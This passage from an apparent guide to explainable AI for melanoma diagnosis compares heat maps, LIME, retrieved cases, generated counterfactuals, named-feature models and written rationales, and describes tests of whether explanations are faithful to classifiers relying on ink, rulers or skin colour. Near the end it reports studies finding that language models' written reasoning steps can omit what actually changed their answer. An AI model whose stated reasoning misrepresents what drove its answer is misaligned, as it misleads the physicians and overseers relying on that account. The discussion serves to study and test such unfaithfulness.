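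She doesn't see the words "ragged edges", because real feature maps have no such names. The zero in the middle is also misleading, because the even pigment there counted against melanoma but looks the same on the map as bare skin that had no effect. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative totals because they probably belong to other categories. This works well for telling a cat from a dog in the same photograph, but evidence for melanoma and for a nevus can lie within the same few millimetres. Developers could run the calculation again for "nevus" and show both maps.

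The maps are also coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe. If the photograph shows 14 mm of skin, each cell covers about a square millimetre, which is too large to pick out a single dot. In one of their examples, the map located a cat but didn't make clear why the network had called it a tiger cat. Combining the map with a finer method showed the cat's stripes. That would help with streaks in a lesion, but not with asymmetry, which is a property of the whole lesion.

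LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin presented in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), needs no access to the inside of the network. It divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with different patches greyed out, and records the classifier's score for each copy. It then fits a simple sum to these scores, giving more influence to the copies that most resemble the original:

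score ≈ w₁ × patch 1 + w₂ × patch 2 + …

LIME codes each patch as 1 if it is visible and 0 if it is grey. If the lower-left patch has a weight w of 0.25, greying it out lowers the melanoma score by about 0.25. LIME can also give a patch a negative weight, which means the patch counts as evidence against melanoma. These weights aren't likelihood ratios, since they describe the classifier's score and not how often such patches occur in melanomas.

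Patches can't explain some properties. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro", where the tone belongs to the whole picture. A mole's asymmetry and size pose the same problem, and greying out patches can change them. If LIME greys out one side of a round mole, the mole becomes asymmetric and its melanoma score may rise. LIME would then count that side as evidence against melanoma, although it was reassuring only because it matched the other side.

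### What a highlighted region leaves open

Suppose the heat map is red at the lower left of the lesion, where the physician finds a ragged border, a grey area and the end of a surgeon's ink mark. Any of the three could have raised the score. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that knowing which part of an image a network uses doesn't tell the user how it uses that part. She shows a photograph of a Siberian husky for which the map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". If the maps for melanoma and nevus are equally alike, neither explains why the classifier chose melanoma. Researchers often show only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem from readers.

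*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) calls this the interpretability gap and describes how physicians fill it. A dermatologist expects the highlighted area to contain a sign of melanoma. If she finds one, she assumes that the classifier used it, although the map shows only which area influenced the score. This is a form of confirmation bias. If she has already counted that sign in her own assessment, attributing the score to it can leave her credence in melanoma too low, as with the overlooked blue-grey patch.

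A heat map is more useful when it highlights something that should be irrelevant. In *Interpretable AI for Dermoscopy Images of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, Defresne, Coutier and colleagues trained a network on photographs with a box covering the whole lesion. It still chose the right one of ten diagnoses 35% of the time, compared with about 18% for guessing from how common each diagnosis was and 73% for a network that saw the whole photograph. The surroundings evidently contained clues to the diagnosis. If a map is red over the skin beside the lesion, the physician has a reason to distrust the score, even without knowing which clue the network used. A map that is red over the lesion is less informative, because the network could be responding to either a hair or a sign of disease there.

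Allen and colleagues describe a 2023 test of whether heat maps match what dermatologists look for. Two dermatologists examined 100 photographs of melanomas that a network had classified correctly, along with maps from Grad-CAM, LIME and three other methods. They graded each lesion's asymmetry, border irregularity and colour variation from 0 to 2, then graded how well the maps matched these features on three-point scales. They left out diameter because most of the photographs had no scale. Grad-CAM did best, with total or partial agreement in 93.6% of the comparisons, and the dermatologists preferred it and a variant called Grad-CAM++ to the other methods.

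Most of that 93.6% was partial agreement, meaning the grades differed by one point, and Grad-CAM agreed totally in only 40% of comparisons. Two grades picked at random from a three-point scale are within one point of each other 78% of the time, so partial agreement is weak evidence of a match.

For asymmetry, the dermatologists graded the shape and colours of the map itself, so an asymmetric map on an asymmetric lesion counted as agreement regardless of which areas were red. LIME had the highest rate of total agreement on asymmetry, 57.5%, but the researchers attributed this to its irregular patches, which make a symmetric map almost impossible. Every lesion in the test was a melanoma that the network had classified correctly, so the results can't show whether the maps look different for harmless moles or for the network's mistakes.

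### Similar cases and altered images

Software can show a physician similar lesions with known diagnoses instead of marking her photograph. Chanda and colleagues cite a 2022 review in which seven of 29 studies of dermoscopic images used this method, called content-based image retrieval. The software runs every photograph in an archive through a neural network and stores the list of numbers that one of the network's last layers produces for each. It does the same for the new photograph, measures how far the new list is from each stored one, and displays the closest matches with their diagnoses.

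For the asymmetric lesion, the screen might show ten photographs, seven labelled "melanoma" and three "nevus". This comes close to showing how often similar lesions turn out to be melanoma, but the physician can't take the probability to be 70%. If half of the archive's lesions are melanomas but only 5% of the lesions she sees are, correcting for that difference lowers the estimate to about 11%. The estimate is also imprecise because it rests on only ten cases. Even if they were a random sample of similar lesions, the corrected 95% interval would run from about 3% to 42%.

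The result also depends on what makes two lesions similar. The network may match photographs because both lesions have streaks, or because both photographs contain hair or came from the same camera. Software usually resizes photographs before the network processes them, so the network can match a 4 mm lesion with a 12 mm one. The physician can notice some of these problems by looking at the photographs, which is an advantage over a list of numbers. But she still has to guess which shared property mattered, so Rudin's objection applies here too.

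Retrieved cases are the actual basis for a model's classification only if the model classifies by comparing cases. A network that computes its score first and retrieves similar cases afterwards may have used information that those cases don't show. Rudin suggests case-based reasoning as one way to build a model that is interpretable from the start. A simple version would classify the lesion by a vote of the ten cases on the screen.

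Software can also generate images that never came from a patient. Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Dermatological Diagnostics*, adapted a method called ABELE to skin lesions. It relies on an autoencoder, a pair of networks of which one compresses a photograph into 256 numbers and the other reconstructs a photograph from them. To explain a classification, ABELE:

1. compresses the lesion's photograph into its 256 numbers;
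2. generates many variations of those numbers, turns each one back into an image, and has the classifier label it;
3. fits a small decision tree that predicts the labels from the numbers;
4. uses the tree's rules to generate examples, which the classifier labels the same way as the original, and counterexamples, which it labels differently.

ABELE also makes a heat map by subtracting each example from the original and taking the median difference at every pixel.

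A physician can't interpret the decision tree's rules. For one lesion that the classifier called a nevus, the tree predicted basal cell carcinoma instead if number 7 fell to −1.01 or below. Nobody knows what number 7 means clinically, so the interface shows images to the physician. Beside her patient's asymmetric lesion, she might see a rounder one labeled "nevus".

This directly answers the question of why the lesion is a melanoma rather than a nevus. She could reasonably suspect that asymmetry made the difference, but the generated lesion may also be paler and have a smoother edge. To isolate asymmetry, the software would have to change only the shape, which ABELE is not designed to do. It chooses the counterexample by how close its 256 numbers are to the original's, and changing one of those numbers can alter several visible properties.

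No pathologist has examined the generated lesion in a counterexample, so the label "nevus" means only that the classifier called it one. Unlike a retrieved case with a biopsy result, the counterexample is evidence about the classifier rather than about skin lesions. A physician who treats the generated nevus as a typical harmless mole could learn the classifier's mistakes.

Rare diagnoses make the images harder to generate. In the system that Metta and colleagues trained, the error in reconstructing a photograph ranged from 0.08 to 0.24, depending on how common the diagnosis was. A standard autoencoder had tended to produce the same few images, which the researchers overcame partly by starting with images of 7 by 7 pixels and increasing the resolution in stages. The 156 people they surveyed, about a quarter of whom had medical training, found the examples more helpful than the counterexamples.

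### Named features

A model can also predict clinical features first and derive the diagnosis from them. Chanda and colleagues built such a system for telling melanomas from nevi. They started with all 3,611 images, showing 1,981 lesions, of biopsied melanomas and nevi in the public collection HAM10000. Fourteen dermatologists chose from a fixed list the features that explained each diagnosis and outlined those features on the images. One dermatologist annotated every image, and the other 13 annotated between 200 and 300 lesions each, so at least two people assessed every lesion.

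The list has ten criteria for melanoma and eight for a nevus. The melanoma criteria include grey patterns, thick or branched lines, white lines or areas, black dots near the edge, and an off-centre area without structure. Three others apply only to the palms and soles, the face, or scars. The nevus criteria include having only one pattern and one colour.

The network learns to predict these features instead of the diagnosis. It is trained to name the features that the dermatologists chose and to produce, for each one, a Grad-CAM map that overlaps with their outlines. A fixed rule then gives the diagnosis, which is melanoma if the network detects at least two melanoma criteria and nevus otherwise. The team chose a threshold of two because it gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity, and because the resulting rule resembles the 7-point checklist that dermatologists use to score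 suspicious lesions.

For the physician's lesion, the screen might read "melanoma: strong evidence of grey patterns and thick lines", with a white outline around each feature. "Strong" means the network's calibrated score for the feature is above 0.7. The team used outlines because the dermatologists they consulted complained that coloured heat maps hid the lesion.

On the test images, the system had a balanced accuracy of 81%, compared with 80% for a plain network trained only on diagnoses. It also did better than the plain version with six of eight network designs. The 95% interval around the 81% runs from about 76% to 86%, so the system could still be a few points worse than a plain network. The average intensity of its maps was 36 times as high inside the lesion as outside, compared with four times for the plain network. Some of that difference was expected because the system's training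 rewarded maps that matched the dermatologists' outlines.

The physician can look for each feature herself, and she can see from the rule how the diagnosis depended on them. If the system detected exactly two melanoma features and she finds that one is absent, the diagnosis changes to nevus. If it detected three, removing one leaves the diagnosis the same. But the rule counts every feature equally, so she would still need a likelihood ratio beside each one. She also can't see how the system detects each feature, because it uses a neural network to detect a grey pattern, and ink could cause an error.

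Annotating images for a named-feature model takes a lot of specialist time. A plain classifier needs only a diagnosis for each lesion, which hospitals already have from the biopsy. If each image took two minutes, the dermatologist who annotated all 3,611 would have spent about 120 hours. Chanda and colleagues point out that two earlier projects had feature annotations for only 1,023 and 554 images, too few to cover rare types of lesion.

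The team also told the annotators each lesion's diagnosis so that misdiagnoses wouldn't spoil the data. But a dermatologist who knows that a lesion is a melanoma may find a grey pattern she would otherwise have missed. The network could then learn to report grey patterns in anything that looks like a melanoma, and the feature would partly restate the diagnosis instead of supporting it.

Dermatologists often disagree about features as well. In the first phase of their reader study, Chanda and colleagues had clinicians diagnose lesions without AI and choose features from the same list. They measured the overlap between two people's choices on a scale from 0 to 1. If each person names two features and they share one, the overlap is 0.5. The overlap between pairs of clinicians averaged only 0.28, partly because some pairs also disagreed about the diagnosis. The overlap between the system and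 a clinician averaged 0.27, so the system agreed with clinicians about as little as they agreed with one another.

One annotator's habits can also affect the explanations that every later user sees. The list included "melanoma simulator", meaning a nevus that looks like a melanoma, and one annotator chose it for most of the nevi. The team combined all the annotators' choices into one set of labels, so this became the system's most common reason for calling a lesion a nevus. Many clinicians in the study disagreed with that reason. Requiring two annotators to agree on each feature might have prevented this, but it would also have removed signs that only one of them had noticed.

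A fixed list also excludes evidence. This one omits size, and it counts an asymmetric combination of patterns or colours as a sign of a nevus when no melanoma criteria are present. So the system could never give "asymmetry and size", the reasons in the running case. If the lesion had no other suspicious features, the system would call it a nevus. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that by limiting the network to features dermatologists know, they give up patterns that only a network might find.

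How much this reduces accuracy seems to vary. Defresne and colleagues, who work for a company that develops such software, replaced their network's diagnosis with the seven signs of the 7-point checklist. Its accuracy in separating malignant from benign lesions fell from 85.2% to 76.8%. But they had only 1,011 annotated images and retrained only the last step of the network, whereas Chanda and colleagues had over three times as many images and included the outlines in training. The drop may therefore be due more to the amount of annotation than to named features in general. Defresne and colleagues suggest recovering some accuracy by adding a term for evidence outside the seven signs, though the physician couldn't check what that term contained.

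They also measure asymmetry directly. Their software outlines the lesion, flips it across an axis, and divides the area where the two shapes overlap by the total area they cover. If a lesion of 1,000 pixels and its mirror image share 800, they cover 1,200 together, and the score is 0.67. A perfectly symmetric lesion would score 1. The software also takes colour into account. This score is more precise than the word "asymmetric", and the malignant lesions in their data tended to have fewer axes of symmetry. But the measurement is separate from the network's prediction, so it describes the lesion without explaining why the network flagged it.

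### Written rationales

The system built by Chanda and colleagues takes its text from a fixed list, but a **vision-language model** composes its own sentences. It is a neural network that takes in both images and text. One part converts the photograph into lists of numbers in the format that the model uses for words. The language part then produces the answer one word or word fragment at a time, choosing each from probabilities that depend on the photograph, the question and the text so far. Developers set these probabilities by training the model on large amounts of text and on images paired with text, such as captions and medical reports.

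For the running case, such a model might write that the lesion is suspicious for melanoma because it is asymmetric, has an irregular border and several shades of brown, and measures more than 6 mm across. This reads like a colleague's note, and it includes properties of the whole lesion that a heat map can't express. But if the photograph has no scale, it doesn't support the statement about size. Descriptions of melanomas often mention a diameter above 6 mm, so the model is likely to write this whatever the lesion's size. It could have written "irregular border" for the same reason, and the physician might be less likely to question that.

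A model's written rationale can affect its diagnosis only if the model writes the rationale first, so that it becomes part of the input for the diagnosis. Reasons written after "melanoma" can't have influenced that answer, although both may stem from the same parts of the photograph. A description written first may still have made no difference, because the model also has the photograph and might have given the same diagnosis after a different description. Testing is therefore needed to tell whether a rationale matches what drove the answer.

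A developer can also ask a vision-language model to explain a separate classifier's answer. For example, if the classifier reports "melanoma, 80%", the developer gives the vision-language model that result and the photograph, and asks for reasons. The vision-language model receives none of the classifier's internal calculations, so it can describe only what might lead someone to call this lesion a melanoma. Its rationale could mention asymmetry even if the classifier had responded to ink in the photograph. The same model might have written a fluent paragraph about the lesion's more even areas if the classifier had reported "nevus".

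Such a rationale can still be useful as a second description of the lesion, and the physician can check each statement against what she sees. She shouldn't treat it as information about the classifier unless the developer also passes on something the classifier computed, such as the features it detected. Metta and colleagues propose having a language model describe ABELE's examples and counterexamples, and then testing the combination with medical professionals. The physician would depend on the classifier, the image generator and the language model all working properly. Rudin already considers separate explanation models a drawback because people have to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

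A written rationale adds the chance to ask follow-up questions. The physician can ask what counts against melanoma, or whether the dark area could be a harmless keratosis, and get an answer in ordinary language. The model generates these answers the same way it generated the original rationale, so their consistency doesn't show that the classifier reached its conclusion the way they describe.

### Matching the form to the question

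Named features with outlines seem the best starting point for deciding whether to biopsy. The physician can check them against the lesion and work out how the diagnosis depends on them. The developer should add a weight for each feature and a measured value for asymmetry where possible. Retrieved cases are a good supplement when the lesion doesn't fit the listed features and the archive contains enough similar lesions. Heat maps are probably more useful to developers looking for faults than to a physician deciding about one patient. A language model can make any of these explanations easier to read, but it should restate what the classifier and the measurements supply without adding reasons.

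In the table, "unverified" means the text may contain an answer, but the way the model produces the text doesn't ensure the answer is right.

| Form | Which part influenced the score? | Which property mattered? | How strong is the evidence? | What would change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM heat map | Yes, coarsely | No | Only compared with other regions | No |
| LIME | Yes, by patch | No | Effect on the score only | Only the effect of hiding patches |
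| Retrieved cases | No | Only by comparing images | Roughly, after correcting for the archive | No |
| Generated examples and counterexamples | Roughly, from the added heat map | Only by comparing images | No | Yes, by example |
| Named features | Yes, if outlined | Yes, if on the list | Only if weights are shown | Yes, from the rule |
| Written rationale | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified |

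## Checking that the stated reasons are the model's own

A heat map can highlight a ragged border that had no effect on the model's score. Such an explanation is **plausible**, meaning that it seems reasonable to the physician, but it isn't faithful to what determined that score. Plausibility depends on what dermatologists expect to see in a melanoma, so a developer can produce a plausible explanation without examining the model.

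An unfaithful explanation leads the physician to check the wrong thing. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, cite a study in which surgical ink on the skin raised a certified network's melanoma scores and lowered its specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%. Even if the network caught every melanoma, a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of at most 6.3 on clean skin and 1.8 on marked skin. In a clinic where 5% of lesions are melanomas, a positive result would therefore raise the probability of melanoma to at most 25% without ink and 9% with it. Suppose ink raised the score, but the explanation lists asymmetry and size. The physician finds that the lesion is asymmetric and sees no reason to doubt the 25%. If the explanation had mentioned the ink, she could have cleaned the skin and taken another photograph.

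Only a test of the model can reveal the mistake. The usual tests involve changing something in the photograph or the network and seeing what happens to the score or the explanation.

### Hiding the highlighted region

Chanda and colleagues tested the Grad-CAM heat map for each photograph by scrambling the pixels it marked as important and measuring how much the network's output changed. A larger change meant a more faithful map. Which pixels count as important depends on the cutoff applied to the map, so they repeated the test at cutoffs from 5 to 95, with 200 images at each.

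For the asymmetric lesion, the map would pass if, for example, the score fell from 80% to 30% when the developer scrambled the red patch at the lower left, but only to 78% when she scrambled an equally large patch elsewhere in the lesion. If the two drops are about equal, the map fails. She needs the second patch because a block of random pixels is unlike anything in the training images and may change the score wherever it is.

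The test can reject an accurate map. If a grey area at the lower left and streaks at the upper right are each enough for a high score, scrambling one of them barely changes the score, even though the network used both. The test can also pass an explanation that names the wrong property. Scrambling the lower-left patch removes the ragged border, the grey area and the end of the ink mark together, so a drop in the score confirms only the location. The test also can't check asymmetry, for the same reason that LIME can't.

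Chanda and colleagues also argue that, because ink and rulers almost always lie outside the lesion, a system whose maps stay mostly inside it has probably not learned to rely on them. This assumes that the maps show what the network used, but training also rewarded maps for matching the dermatologists' outlines. In addition, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, describe ink marks on the lesion itself, as well as on skin and hair.

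A harsher test is to hide the whole lesion, as Defresne and colleagues did. *CAMEO* (2026) reports that when Bissoto and colleagues tried this with classifiers trained on two dermoscopy collections, the classifiers stayed accurate. The classifiers must have been using rulers, ink, hair or the edges of the frame, so no list of clinical features could have fully explained their scores.

### Randomising the weights

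If a developer replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers, a heat map that explains the network should change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed this test and illustrates the idea with a model that has only two inputs:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

A gradient-based explanation of this model is the pair (w₁, w₂), since each weight is the rate at which the output changes with its input. If the weights change from 3 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 2, the explanation must change too. In a deep network, the tester randomises all the weights at once, one layer after another until all are random, or one layer at a time while the others keep their trained weights, and compares each new explanation map with the original.

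A related test is to retrain the network on the same photographs with shuffled labels, so that the label "melanoma" is unrelated to the lesion. A map that looks the same afterwards can't be showing evidence of melanoma.

Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, fail this check. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that they depend on neither the network's weights nor its training data. Guided Grad-CAM is the combined method that brought out the tiger cat's stripes, but those stripes were in the photograph whatever the network had learned. A method that picks out edges would trace a melanoma's ragged border just as neatly for a network that had learned nothing.

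A saliency method can pass the randomisation test with one network and fail it with another. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a method whose maps turned to noise when the researchers randomised one network, but which failed the test with a different network. The developer of a melanoma classifier therefore has to run the test on her own classifier rather than rely on a published result for another network.

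Even then, a pass shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. The map could change completely when she randomises them and still have highlighted the border when the classifier was relying on the ink. I'd use this test only to rule methods out. It would work for written rationales too. If a language model explains a classifier's answers just as fluently when the classifier's weights are random as when they are trained, the physician can't learn anything about either classifier from the explanations.

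### Changing one clinical feature

The obvious way to test whether a score depended on a feature is to change that feature and leave the rest of the lesion alone, but this is hard to do in a photograph. Rahman and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, on a public collection of skin lesion images. The model has a control for each of the seven features on the 7-point checklist. The researchers move one control from 0 to 1, keep the other six fixed, and record how a melanoma classifier's score changes.

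Even here, a control can change features other than its own. Four of the seven controls, including those for pigmentation and blood vessels, raised their own feature more than any other control did. But the pigmentation control raised the measured blue-white veil more than twice as much as it raised pigmentation (7.2 against 3.2 standard deviations). So if the score rises when this control is used, pigmentation may not be the cause.

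The team then tested the method on cases where the right answer was known, by training classifiers to detect a single feature. The first attempt failed, because a classifier meant to detect blue-white veil responded about four times as strongly to the controls for vessels and pigmentation as to the control for veil. Hardly any training images had a veil, and those with the highest veil labels also differed in their vessels and pigment network. After the researchers matched the training images on the other six features, the method identified the right feature for all 16 classifiers tested, which covered four features. A common alternative, which looks for a direction in the network's internal numbers that separates images with a feature from images without it, was right for 11 of the 16.

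In another test, 18 classifiers were trained on shuffled labels, so they learned nothing about melanoma. Changing a feature still produced statistically significant changes in their scores. To pass the check, a change must therefore be clearly larger than the changes in these classifiers, not just statistically significant.

Pigmentation met that standard. Raising it increased the melanoma score in all 15 classifiers trained on one collection and all six trained on another. Once the team had put the scores on a common scale, the increase was about four times as large as in the shuffled-label classifiers. In the first group, the average increase would move a score of 5% to about 54%. An explanation that cited darker pigment would probably have been faithful for these classifiers, at least on images like those in the test. The effect of regression (scar-like areas where part of the lesion has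 faded) did not replicate in the second collection.

Neither asymmetry nor diameter is on the checklist. A developer could test asymmetry without a generator by replacing one half of the lesion with the mirror image of the other. If, according to the explanation, asymmetry doubled the odds of melanoma, the odds given by the score should then fall by at least half. She would have to mirror each half in turn, because one of the resulting lesions has the grey area twice and the other doesn't have it. If the score falls only when the grey area disappears, asymmetry was not the reason.

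### Adding an irrelevant object

Testing for a ruler or an ink mark is easier, because the developer can paste one into the photograph without altering the lesion. The score should barely change, and she should check individual lesions as well as the average, since increases for some lesions can cancel decreases for others.

If adding a ruler to the image raises the score from 20% to 60%, the classifier is faulty. Its explanation is still faithful if the screen now lists "ruler" as a reason, and the physician can then discount the score. If the screen still lists "asymmetry and size", the explanation is faulty too, and she has no warning that the ruler affected the score.

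Many audits instead test whether a ruler's presence can be detected from the network's internal numbers. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) show in *ICON decomposition* how this misleads. They pasted the outline of a microscope lens into melanoma photographs and trained ten networks, varying the share of melanomas with the lens from none to 90%. The more often the lens had accompanied melanoma, the more a network relied on it. The network trained without the lens still registered it in its early layers, as it would any shape, but filtered it out before the final score. Two standard kinds of audit nevertheless assigned the lens some importance in this network, and one put its importance as high as 12% when the lens was common among the melanomas in the audit images.

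Rane and colleagues' own method, ICON, divides the variation in each layer's numbers among the listed objects and diagnoses, allowing for correlations between them. It attributed under 1% of the variation in the last two layers of the clean network to the lens, but up to 43% of the variation in the final score in the networks trained to rely on the lens. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) draws the same distinction between a cue that a model encodes and one it relies on, and recommends changing the cue while preserving the clinical content.

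A developer can only add objects she has thought of, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that networks can also exploit image cues that people don't notice.

### Rulers, ink and colour in the training images

Such cues are common in the photographs that developers train on. Wegley and colleagues examined all 25,331 images in the 2019 release of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration and found darkened corners or a dark circular frame in 9,187 of them (36%), rulers in 3,445 (14%) and ink in 621 (2.5%). A network learns to rely on a cue only if it is more common with some diagnoses than with others. This can easily happen, for example, if a physician uses a pen or a ruler mainly when a lesion worries her.

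In another collection, HAM10000, some photographs have a ruler in the upper right corner, and *CAMEO* reports that a heat-map method called Grad-CAM++ consistently highlights it. *CAMEO* attributes this to the method's strong response to sharp, high-contrast edges. If so, the highlight is a fault in the map, and the network may be ignoring the ruler. Erasing the ruler from the photograph and comparing the network's scores before and after would show whether the network uses it.

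*CAMEO*'s remedy is to set the map to zero in the top 30% and right 40% of the image. This is reasonable for making lesion outlines for further training, but it would be a bad idea on a physician's screen. If the network did use the ruler, the cleaned map would look more like a dermatologist's reasoning but be less faithful to the network's.

Colour can also be a cue. *From What to How* (2025) finds that a classifier built on WhyLesion-CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, treated a reddish background as a sign that a lesion was not melanoma. When the researchers altered the red in the test photographs, the share of melanomas the classifier recognised fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, so it missed about twice as many. Its accuracy on the other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. Different lighting in a clinic could have a similar effect, and a reason such as "no atypical pigment" would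 not alert the physician to it.

### What a model can know about size

"Larger than 6 mm" is the easiest of the stated reasons to doubt, because a photograph has no absolute scale. A 4 mm lesion photographed at 50 pixels per millimetre and an 8 mm lesion photographed at 25 are both 200 pixels wide. *GraphDerm* (Yousefzadeh, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2025) states that nobody can infer physical scale from raw pixels alone. Cropping or resizing the photograph makes size even harder to judge.

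When an explanation includes diameter as a reason, the model might be using the share of the photograph that the lesion fills. That share tracks real size if every picture comes from the same device at the same magnification and nobody crops them. Otherwise, it mostly reflects how the photographer held the camera. The model might instead be responding to something that tends to accompany size, such as a greater number of colours.

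The model might also be using a ruler in the photo. It could be working out the lesion's width from the marks, which would be a sound basis for calling it large. Or it could have learned that lesions with a ruler beside them are more often melanomas, in which case "large" actually means that somebody thought the lesion was worth measuring.

Yousefzadeh and colleagues show that software can measure lesions properly. One network finds the ruler. A formula then counts how often two ruler pixels lie a given distance apart, and this count peaks at the spacing of the marks. A second network converts the result into pixels per millimetre, which the software can use to compute the lesion's dimensions from its outline. The estimate of pixels per millimetre was off by 1.5 on average, which could move a lesion across a cutoff such as 6 mm. A lesion 185 pixels wide measures 6.2 mm at 30 pixels per millimetre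 and 5.9 mm at 31.5. The complete system also classified lesions better than one that used images alone, but it was also given the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, so the improvement may not come from size.

Most photographs have no ruler to help. The team set aside 5,704 images with visible rulers from the same 25,331, many more than Wegley and colleagues counted, but that still leaves more than three-quarters without one.

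A developer can test whether a model measures a lesion's diameter, responds to its apparent size, or relies on the ruler's presence. If she enlarges the whole photograph, including the ruler, by 50%, the lesion's real diameter is unchanged, so a model that measures diameter should give the same score. If the score rises, the model is responding to apparent size. If she changes only the spacing of the ruler's marks, a model that reads them should give a different score. If she removes the ruler and the score falls for small and large lesions alike, the ruler's presence was the cue. When a photograph has no ruler and its magnification is unknown, the interface shouldn't mention millimetres, and the physician can measure the lesion herself.

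### The audit of five skin classifiers

The tests described so far start with a feature the classifier is suspected of using, such as pigment or a ruler. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a preprint from May 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues instead used the images to find which features to suspect. They examined five classifiers: two from academic work, two from smartphone apps, and one modelled on the winner of a 2020 competition.

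For each classifier, the researchers trained an image generator to alter a photograph until the classifier changed its answer, while keeping the result realistic and close to the original. They modified an existing method so that the generator would change only what affected the classifier's output. This gave each photograph a "benign" and a "malignant" version. Two dermatologists independently reviewed thousands of these images, both dermoscopic and ordinary. Without knowing which version was which, they said which looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words.

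Darker pigment was the most frequent difference for every classifier. For four of the five, it counted toward melanoma, as it does for dermatologists. For ModelDerm, it counted toward a benign lesion in dermoscopic images, a type of image it had never been trained on. Several classifiers also responded to the number of colours, an atypical pigment network or a blue-white veil, so an explanation that named such features could have been partly right about them.

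But the classifiers also responded to the skin around the lesion. Hair usually made them more likely to classify a dermoscopic image as benign. One app, Scanoma, flagged a harmless lesion partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves. Many pairs differed in how pink the background was, and the dermatologists noted this difference in up to 42% of pairs for the competition-style classifier. Darker background skin went with malignant classifications for all five classifiers. Sometimes the darkening was at the edge of the lesion, which in effect enlarged it, and sometimes it spread over the whole background. The researchers couldn't tell whether the classifiers were responding to darker skin or to dimmer light, but either would be worrying for patients with dark skin.

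To check one of these findings directly, the team shifted the colour of 20,260 photographs and ran the classifiers again. With pinker images, DeepDerm, one of the academic classifiers, classified more lesions as benign and Scanoma classified more as malignant, as the generated images had suggested. So a stated reason could be faithful for one classifier and false for another that gave the same answer about the same lesion. The audit also shows that plausibility is a poor guide to quality. Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which image looked malignant, although other classifiers were more accurate.

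The method has its own limitations. The dermatologists could report only differences they noticed and could describe. The number of pairs in which they saw a difference is a rough measure of how much that difference influences the score, since a change too subtle to notice may move the score a great deal. Cues that were rare in the photographs, such as adhesive patches, were unlikely to appear in the results.

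None of the five is a current model. The newer audits, by Rahman, Rane and their colleagues and in *From What to How*, test networks that researchers trained or adapted themselves, so they show that classifiers still pick up such cues but not whether DEXI or PanDerm relies on them. Access is part of the problem, since DeGrave and colleagues wanted to include other prominent classifiers but the developers declined to share the full models.

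### When a feature's name doesn't fit its score

When a model derives its diagnosis from scores for named features, those scores do produce the answer. The explanation can still be misleading if there is **concept leakage**, where a score named after one feature also carries other information that the diagnosis depends on.

Suppose a developer trains the feature detectors and the final diagnosis step together and rewards the network for correct diagnoses. If ink appears more often in training images of melanoma, the network can improve its diagnoses by raising the score for "grey patterns" whenever it detects ink. The physician then reads "strong evidence of grey patterns" about a lesion that has none. She may notice that error, but she is unlikely to notice when grey patterns are present and the ink raises their score from 0.75 to 0.95, because her screen labels both scores "strong". The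 final step can still use the difference between the two scores to make its diagnosis.

Chanda and colleagues' fixed rule partly closes this gap, because it counts the melanoma features the network detects without using their exact scores. But ink could still lead the network to detect a feature, and the annotators knew each diagnosis, which may have influenced their labels.

A feature score can also stop matching its name when the photographs come from somewhere else. Rahman and colleagues trained a feature detector on expert labels and tested it on 200 images from another centre. They measured how often it scored a randomly chosen lesion with a feature above one without it. It did so 84% to 92% of the time for streaks, regression and blue-white veil, but only 58% of the time for an atypical pigment network, where guessing would give 50%. A physician who read "atypical pigment network" in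 an explanation of those images would have learned almost nothing about the pigment network.

The developer can use the pasted ink mark as a test here too, watching the feature scores as well as the diagnosis. She can also ask a dermatologist who doesn't know the diagnoses to correct the feature scores, then run the final step again. A large fall in accuracy suggests that the original scores carried information beyond the features. It isn't proof, because dermatologists often disagree about features and the corrections may be wrong. ICON reports how much of the variation in a network's numbers the listed features leave unexplained. A large remainder means the list is incomplete, though what's missing could be a harmless subtlety or an ink mark.

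### Reasoning written out in steps

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice known as **chain of thought**. These steps can influence the answer, but they may leave out other important influences. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies, including one Anthropic published in 2025, showing that these steps don't always represent how the model reached its answer. The paper adds that users often don't see the steps themselves and may instead see a summary by a smaller model, or just a label such as "analysing".

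A developer could test the model's stated steps in the same way, by adding a sentence to the referral note saying that a previous doctor suspected melanoma. If the model's answer changes from nevus to melanoma but its steps discuss only the border and the colours, they omit what changed the answer. The developer could also edit a step, replacing "asymmetric" with "symmetric", and let the model continue from there. If the diagnosis stays the same across many lesions, that step probably didn't affect it, although the model may also have relied on the photograph when the text contradicted it.

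Lack and colleagues argue that a model's written reasoning steps do harm beyond being wrong. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the software seem like a thinking colleague that a physician could trust with a judgement. They say she hands the judgement over when she also believes the software knows more than she does. They mention a study in which some participants who saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts concluded that "the model must know something I don't". They want developers and trainers to discourage people from asking models for reasons at all.

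This is an argument, not an experiment, and they acknowledge that the evidence from everyday use is largely anecdotal. Their recommendation also seems too broad, since the physician can still check a statement such as "there is a grey area at the lower left" against the lesion. The argument is much stronger against "I therefore concluded that this is a melanoma", which she cannot check.

### Does an explanation have to be faithful?

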